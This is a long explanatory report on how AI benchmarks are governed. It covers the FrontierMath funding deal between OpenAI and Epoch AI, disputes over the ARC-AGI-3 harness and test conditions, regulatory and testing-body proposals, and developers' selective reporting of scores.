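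Review by competitors puts their conflicts of interest to use. A chip company has the knowledge and the motive to find a rival's shortcut, while a volunteer conference reviewer may have neither. But the same companies vote on the rules, so they may all be content with a test that makes the whole industry look good. Customers and smaller companies that don't submit entries have less influence.

MLPerf's method is also harder to use for testing what closed models can do. MLPerf's entrants can inspect each other's code, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to show each other much more sensitive material to prove that a model had never seen the test.

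MLCommons has tried a different design for chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark, which rival companies helped to build, was released in December 2024. It tests safety rather than capability, measuring how often a model gives unsafe answers in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons published a practice set and kept the official prompts private. A model gets the middle grade, "good", if its rate of unsafe answers is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, and no model earned it in the first round. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were rated "very good" and GPT-4o "good".

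### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks but doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score. Article 15, on high-risk systems, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Article 51 classifies general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and regulators can assess those capabilities with benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a threshold that is much easier to apply than a benchmark. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks later.

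Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers therefore choose and run most of the tests themselves, within the code of practice. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model.

The Commission has received warnings about relying on popular tests. Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* (2025) mentions a Commission paper on benchmarks from February 2025, when experts were already complaining that many tests were inadequate or easy to game.

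American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer still chooses the tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised but may have no say in which tests the company chose.

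### Proposals for an AI crash-test body

Car safety is a popular model for a stronger arrangement. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Frazier (2023) used it to argue for one, warning that regulators would fall behind without an independent auditor. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the faults in SWE-bench Verified, contains a more detailed plan.

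Under this plan, a developer would send a nearly final model to an outside tester at least a week before release and say which tests it wants. The tester would run them under standard conditions, add a second result using the developer's own harness if asked, and publish everything at launch. Testers could also write new benchmarks and run developers' private ones on competitors' models. Someone other than OpenAI could then use GDPval's 1,100 unpublished tasks.

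The essay's example is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings in Europe since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they criticized the tests as so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests repeatedly, and it says that ratings from different periods are not comparable.

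The essay acknowledges that AI developers have less reason to join, because unclear comparisons currently suit all of them. It suggests that they might join if one company submitted first and made the others' refusal conspicuous, or if large buyers demanded outside results before signing contracts. Pressure from buyers seems more dependable, since a developer with a weak model loses little by staying out of a voluntary ranking. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that other fields built their testing regimes in response to crises, which suggests that the incentive may come late.

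The comparison with cars is also imperfect because training a model on published test items may only teach it the answers, whereas redesigning a car to pass a published crash test usually makes it safer. An AI testing body would therefore have to keep many of its items secret and write new ones far more often than Euro NCAP changes its crash tests.

A week is enough for automatic tests, as the report on Kimi K3 shows. It would be barely enough at best for METR to measure a time horizon, which takes one to two weeks, and far too short for 2,000 hours of expert grading on GDPval. Writing good tests takes even longer and costs more. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build, so one or two could use up a large part of CAISI's budget.

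Political pressure is a more serious objection, because it has already affected CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. The pause was not complete, since the joint report on Kimi K3 still appeared in July. But in November ABC News reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent head, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

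Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. ABC News notes that some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. But buyers can't use unpublished results. It would be harder to stop a tester from publishing if it had several funders and no government owner, as the essay proposes.

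The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, but the order rules out mandatory licensing. On August 3, the White House said the voluntary framework was final but did not disclose the document or its metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

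Secrecy has a justification here, because a public test of hacking ability could help attackers and leak into training data. But outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its items, and nobody outside the government can do that with a classified test. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Liu proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take time, but someone other than the test's maker would have checked the questions.

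## Agreeing who pays, who owns the questions and who may see them

When a developer pays an outside organisation to build a benchmark, they have to agree who will own the questions, who may see the answers and who may publish the scores. OpenAI made such a deal with Epoch AI over the math test FrontierMath. The public learned the terms only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test.

### From the commission to the apology

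FrontierMath consists of original, unpublished math problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

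Epoch AI announced the test on November 8, 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described the work of more than 60 mathematicians and reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. The paper did not mention OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as its funder. Epoch AI asked before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the launch of its o3 model in December.

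OpenAI presented o3 on December 20 and announced a score of 25.2%. Epoch AI updated its paper with one sentence thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers still could not see that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

The rest came out in January 2025. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and according to the post, most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and wrote that the organisation "should have pushed harder" for openness, particularly with the mathematicians.

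The contract kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had still been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically.

### What OpenAI had and what it promised

OpenAI had the statements and solutions of the commissioned problems, except for a set of 50 for which Epoch AI planned to give it only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalising this set in January, a month after OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not check the score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

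Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that Glazer planned to choose the held-out problems at random from a larger batch and to test o3 on them before OpenAI had seen any. If the problems were not chosen at random, they might be harder than the rest, and a lower score on them would prove nothing. Testing first matters because a company that has the problem statements can have them solved.

OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the promise covered anything besides training. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it tries ten versions of a model on 200 problems, and each version has a 40% chance of solving each problem. The best of the ten will score about 45% on average, through luck alone, and the developer can announce that score. The developer can also use the test to choose between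 training methods, or hire people to write similar problems.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked OpenAI to disclose any such indirect use. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. His denial went further than the promise Epoch AI had described, but outsiders could not verify it.

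### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own result on April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's test.

OpenAI and Epoch AI had not run the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, and that the two scores may come from different sets of problems, 180 at OpenAI and 290 at Epoch AI. The models differed too. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost, speed and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% was probably the top of a range, and OpenAI had reached it with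 what its chief research officer called "aggressive test-time compute settings".

The choice of problems can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the 180 problems in the older set, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model version, the harness and the computing budget. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

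There is also little sign that the released o3 had memorized the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems. o3 solved 29 problems, and a model that had learned those solutions should have solved far more. This doesn't rule out the indirect uses that worried Marcus, and it applies only to the version that Epoch AI tested.

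### Whether the deal was worth it

The best argument for the deal is that FrontierMath might not exist without it. Epoch AI needed substantial resources to build a test of this size and quality, and OpenAI provided technical expertise as well as money. Nobody can know whether another funder would have paid for it. Epoch AI had received a $4.1 million philanthropic grant in April 2024, but that was general support for all its work.

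Mathematicians can also organise tests themselves. According to Scientific American, a team of leading mathematicians set up First Proof because AI companies were using math to show off their products whether or not the results mattered to the profession. But First Proof runs in rounds, while Epoch AI can run FrontierMath whenever a new model appears.

Later results don't suggest that OpenAI's access gave it a large advantage. In June 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a corrected version of the test, with 87% on the three original tiers of difficulty and 88% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025. Epoch AI also compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and on the held-out problems.

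| | Problems OpenAI has with solutions | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out. But these comparisons could miss a moderate advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so the gap there would have to exceed about 15 points before it was unlikely to be due to chance.

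The secrecy did harm even if OpenAI misused nothing. Mathematicians lost the chance to refuse or ask for different terms before they handed over their work. OpenAI could run the test as often as it liked and choose when to announce a score, while Anthropic and Google had to rely on Epoch AI's runs. For four months, the public record on the test was a score that only OpenAI, the test's owner, had measured.

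Restricted access also meant that few people could look for mistakes. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, second reviews of a sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June 2026, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI found the errors with the help of AI, so human critics might have missed many of them in 2024. Still, a contract could have let a few outside mathematicians inspect the problems in confidence.

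Epoch AI had good reasons to take OpenAI's money, but those reasons don't justify hiding its source. Epoch AI could have named its funder without revealing any of the benchmark's problems or answers. OpenAI might have refused to pay if it had to be named, but Besiroglu himself thought Epoch AI should have insisted.

### What Epoch AI changed

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish both. The front page of its test, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, now lists OpenAI as a supporter. The post on GPT-5.4 shows exactly how access is divided, next to the scores.

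OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4. Scientific American reports that Glazer moved on to this tier after finding, by April 2025, that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing questions. Epoch AI withheld a larger share of the new problems from OpenAI. In Tiers 1–3 it withholds the solutions, but not the statements, for 53 of 290 private problems (18%). In Tier 4 it withheld both for 20 of 48 (42%). The larger held-out set made OpenAI's results easier to check, but competitors still don't have equal access because OpenAI has exclusive access to the rest.

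Epoch AI chose a different ownership arrangement for its newer collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI owns the collection outright and will sell anyone access to the programs that check solutions, although OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

### Terms to settle before anyone writes a question

A benchmark maker should be free to name its funder from the first announcement. Otherwise readers will mistake a sponsored test for an independent one, and once they find out, they may distrust even its accurate results. Disclosure matters most when the funder's own models are in the ranking. DARPA, by contrast, commissioned speech-recognition tests from NIST but did not compete in them. A developer that commissions a benchmark can't offer that safeguard, so it should accept stricter terms on access to the questions.

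Ownership determines who can share, correct and eventually publish the questions. Because OpenAI owns the original FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI can't offer Anthropic the same access or send the problems to an outside auditor unless OpenAI agrees in writing. If a contract leaves ownership unclear, the two sides may learn only in a dispute that each expected to control the test. It is simplest for the benchmark maker to own the questions. A funder that insists on owning them could grant the maker a permanent right to run and correct the test and to show it to auditors.

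The contract should cover access to problem statements and access to answers separately, with a date for each. It should also require a finished held-out set, which Epoch AI lacked in December 2024, before anyone announces a score. If Epoch AI had held out half of its 290 problems instead of 53, it could have detected a gap as small as 11 or 12 points instead of 15. The funder would then have fewer problems for its own use, so the two sides need to settle the split before agreeing on a price. A benchmark maker can avoid withholding answers by using problems that nobody has solved, as in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but solutions to those problems will also eventually leak into training data.

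A ban on training on the test questions has to be in writing and cover other uses too. It should state whether the developer may use the test to compare unfinished models, choose training methods or produce similar questions, and which employees and contractors may open the files. If the promise is only verbal, the two sides may remember different limits, and an employee who sees a colleague using the questions has no text to check. Outsiders can rarely verify compliance, so a benchmark with a written ban still needs a held-out set.

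FrontierMath's contract did give Epoch AI the right to publish results, so it could report a score for o3 that was less than half its funder's figure. If a test maker lacks this right, a developer can pay for a test and suppress the results it dislikes. Epoch AI was also free to publish when Elon Musk's company xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in 2025, because it signed no confidentiality agreement. It reported a score of 2% on Tier 4, or one problem out of 48, and disclosed that connection errors had affected eight of the problems, which probably lowered the score.

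The contract should also cover the funder's own announcements. It could require the funder to say which scores it measured itself, describe the harness and computing budget, and wait for the benchmark's maker to report a result on the held-out set before claiming a record. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to delay its claim about o3 or present it as unconfirmed. A developer with a launch date to meet will resist waiting, so the maker must be able to run the test quickly.

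Contributors should agree to the terms before they submit anything. They need to know who is paying, who will own their questions, which companies will see the questions and whether those companies may use them to improve their own models. Some contributors may want to help the public track AI progress without helping one company speed it up. If they learn about a company's role only after submitting, they can't take back a question that the company already owns and has read. Agreeing to terms early also helps the benchmark's maker, which will need the same small group of experts for its next test.

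Finally, the contract should cover what happens once the test stops being useful. Epoch AI's account of the FrontierMath deal doesn't mention this, though top scores near 88% already make it a practical question. Publishing old problems would let outsiders check past results, but Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to do so. The two sides could agree at the start on a date or score that triggers publication, and on how long the maker must keep records of each model's answers.

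Someone also has to pay for repairs until then. In March 2025 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, so a charity may have paid for some of the repairs to a test whose problems a company owned. A maker that budgets only for writing the questions will have to find money for repairs later, when the test is older and less attractive to funders.

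## Keeping questions secret and fixing the conditions of the test

A contract can settle who owns a benchmark's questions, but testing a closed model still requires sending them to its developer's servers. The tester also has to decide what the model may keep in memory, which tools it may use and how much it may spend. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes rules on both the handling of questions and the test conditions. In 2026, people disputed the conditions for its ARC-AGI-3 test, which could raise a model's score from 63% to nearly 100%.

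### What an ARC-AGI-3 environment asks

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small turn-based games, called environments. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal. In the game tu93, for instance, it has to work out that it is in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words or numbers, and in later levels the model has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

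The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model gets almost no credit for solving a level by trial and error. Later levels also count more. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

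### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize paid members of the public at least $115 to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

ARC Prize can therefore say that people solve 100% of the games, although a given person may fail many of them. The baseline h is also the median among those who completed the level, excluding everyone who gave up. momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that these rules guarantee a high human score and penalize anything below it. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model scoring 60% would beat the average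 tester, but leaderboard readers would probably think it was well behind.

ARC Prize made the target easier soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March 2026 rules, under which the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and the score for a level was capped at 100%. The April paper uses the median of the players who finished and raises the cap to 115%. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 actions, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25% under the March rule and 36% under the April one. The change had little effect on the ranking because every leading model was below 1% at the time, but it affects what a score near 100% means today.

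### Three sets of games and a promise to delete

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. It publishes 25 as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize sends them to developers' servers to test closed models. It reserves the remaining 55 for its annual competition, where entrants hand over their software and ARC Prize's partners run it. ARC Prize never has to send those games to entrants, but this method only works for people willing to submit their whole system.

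ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires each developer to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private set. The policy acknowledges that some leakage is still possible and relies on new versions of the test, roughly once a year, to limit the harm. ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private games have leaked.

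Interpreting that gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier in its paper and as harder in its policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same software, which supports the paper's description. Until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction, outsiders can't use the gap to detect leaks with much confidence.

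In June 2026 the deletion rule conflicted with a developer's safety policy. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days to detect misuse and cyberattacks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and at first it offered no exemption. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because it would not expose its games to this policy. Both sides had a point, since a developer that deletes everything can't investigate an attack afterwards, and a tester whose questions are stored by another organization for a month has to trust everyone with access to them.

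Anthropic later introduced a system meant to give business customers the same privacy as zero retention. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 on the two older ARC-AGI tests and for Fable 5.2 on all three. It still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or 5.1, which were Anthropic's best public models during the summer.

Hiding the games does not stop a developer from generating similar puzzles and training a model on those. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. It cites as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned this numbering. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

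That may not have been enough. The Decoder describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. The Witness results can't settle the question because they don't show what Anthropic trained on.

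### What "verified" covers

ARC Prize introduced the label "verified" in November 2025 because companies were announcing scores they had measured in their own ways. The label applies only to results that ARC Prize has measured itself on hidden games. A panel of outside academics reviews the method but not each result. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about that developer, and donors, who include AI companies, have no say over what ARC Prize tests or publishes. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release.

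ARC Prize's terms are stricter than some evaluators can get. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR published it. ARC Prize asks for less access and keeps more control over publication.

Models with verified scores can still have been tested unequally. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. It tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had twelve runs, at six levels of effort with two harnesses.

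ARC Prize's policy also says that no run on the semi-private set may cost more than $10,000. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* noted that the model had exceeded this limit and announced a hard cap for each game. Yet each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000, and together they cost about $359,000 at list prices. ARC Prize may have had good reasons to spend more on an important model, but waiving a written limit for one company makes the test conditions unequal. It should either enforce the cap or publish the exceptions.

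### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC Prize at first wanted no harness beyond a bare connection to the model, because in its early trials the human ingenuity built into a harness had solved one game but did not carry over to another. With a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the first game and stayed at 0% on the second. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and a model could remember things only by writing them in its reply, which was returned to it on the next turn.

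OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, explains what the standard harness did to the private reasoning a model does before it replies.

1. After each action, the harness discarded it. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
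2. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back over about 42 grids at most.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its interface can keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and replace a long history with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

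The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored five days earlier. But Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, where Sol had done worse than on the public ones, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was better. The article also objects that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the two companies' models were not tested under equal conditions, even though the harness was identical.

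François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the test, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He would still bar any harness built for the benchmark but would allow general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

### 62.7% and 99.9%

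When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The second, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize published the results on the semi-private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
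|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less, because a model that retains its earlier results takes less time over each move.

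In the standard harness, low reasoning effort scored worse than no reasoning. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning must reason in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. At low effort, some of that reasoning would become private and be lost. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the standard score depends on where a model writes its reasoning.

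ARC Prize chose to publish both results and has said it will do the same for future models, with each harness labelled. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with 99.9% and declared the test saturated. It disclosed the harness in a footnote, which described the two changed settings as a better match for real use. But its results table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A reader who skipped the footnote would have thought Astra had improved on Sol by 92 points, when the gain with both models on the same harness was 55 points.

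TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW repeated the misleading comparison in its own launch coverage. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it did not endorse the larger claim about an AGI era that OpenAI's president made at the launch. However, OpenAI's announcement also quoted Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity, a judgement based on the adapter runs.

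### Equal conditions, or each system as people use it

The case for the standard harness is that it compares only models. If each company brings its own software, a higher score may come from the model or the software, and outsiders can't tell which. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. It also argues that a truly general system should cope with a plain interface, because it could write down whatever it needed to remember. Astra did take notes under the standard harness, and they were remarkably compact.

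However, a plain interface can favour some models over others. A harness that discards private reasoning does the most harm to the models that rely on it most, and developers train their models to rely on it. Discarding it also weakens the comparison with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember their reasoning between moves. They had no notepad or programming tools, so the adapter, which restores memory and adds no tools, is arguably closer to their conditions.

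Customers have a more practical reason to look at the adapter's score. They can use the same settings, and should, because they also cut the cost. A company choosing a model for long tasks learns little from how the model performs when its working memory is erased at every step.

The adapter's weakness is that it lets the companies being tested decide what counts as a fair test. Retaining reasoning is a general feature, but the next feature may be more specific to the test. The cloud software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, more than three times the model's verified score. The score could come from general-purpose memory or from strategies suited to these games. If the team used the public games, it means very little, because ARC Prize itself has released a program that scores 100% on that set by replaying human moves.

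By November, the choice of harness could decide which model came first. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Score on ARC Prize's results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
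| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

The last column is saturated, since six models from three companies score above 96% on that page. The middle column still separates the three models in the table, with Anthropic ahead. A buyer could reasonably prefer the last column, while a researcher comparing models could prefer the middle one. But the results page gives a single score for each model without naming the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains only in a note that the scores may come from either harness. That falls short of the labelling ARC Prize promised in September.

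### The five figures that OpenAI revised

News reports in September said that five published metrics for Astra had changed after the launch. OpenAI made the changes in its own announcement, and ARC Prize had no part in them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement page. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. The table adds the figures from a later version of the page.

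| Result | First copy | After republication | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

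Three of the five numbers returned to their original values. The two lasting changes were a trivial gain for Astra and an improvement for a competitor, so the final page does not support the suspicion that OpenAI chose whichever numbers made it look best. But for some hours, when interest in the launch was highest, readers saw a halved hallucination rate and a math score almost ten points lower for a rival.

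OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. One correction fits that account, because the 11.5% for Sol came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said companies might rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, since the model and its settings often still change days before a launch, but he wanted companies to state what they had changed and why.

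The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the announcement. These match the adapter results at max and high effort in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI had probably just replaced one run with a better one. OpenAI says on its page that it reports the maximum score at any effort. Picking the best of six runs added only about a point here, but it can add much more on a noisier test.

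### Arena and the best of many tries

Arena's leaderboard has no answer key, only visitors' votes between two anonymous replies. Arena converts those votes into ratings with a formula like the one for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes.

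Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how each one did, and put only the best on the public leaderboard. The conditions could therefore be unequal even though voters don't know which model they are judging.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Arena. It had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, although Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, as Forlini recounts.

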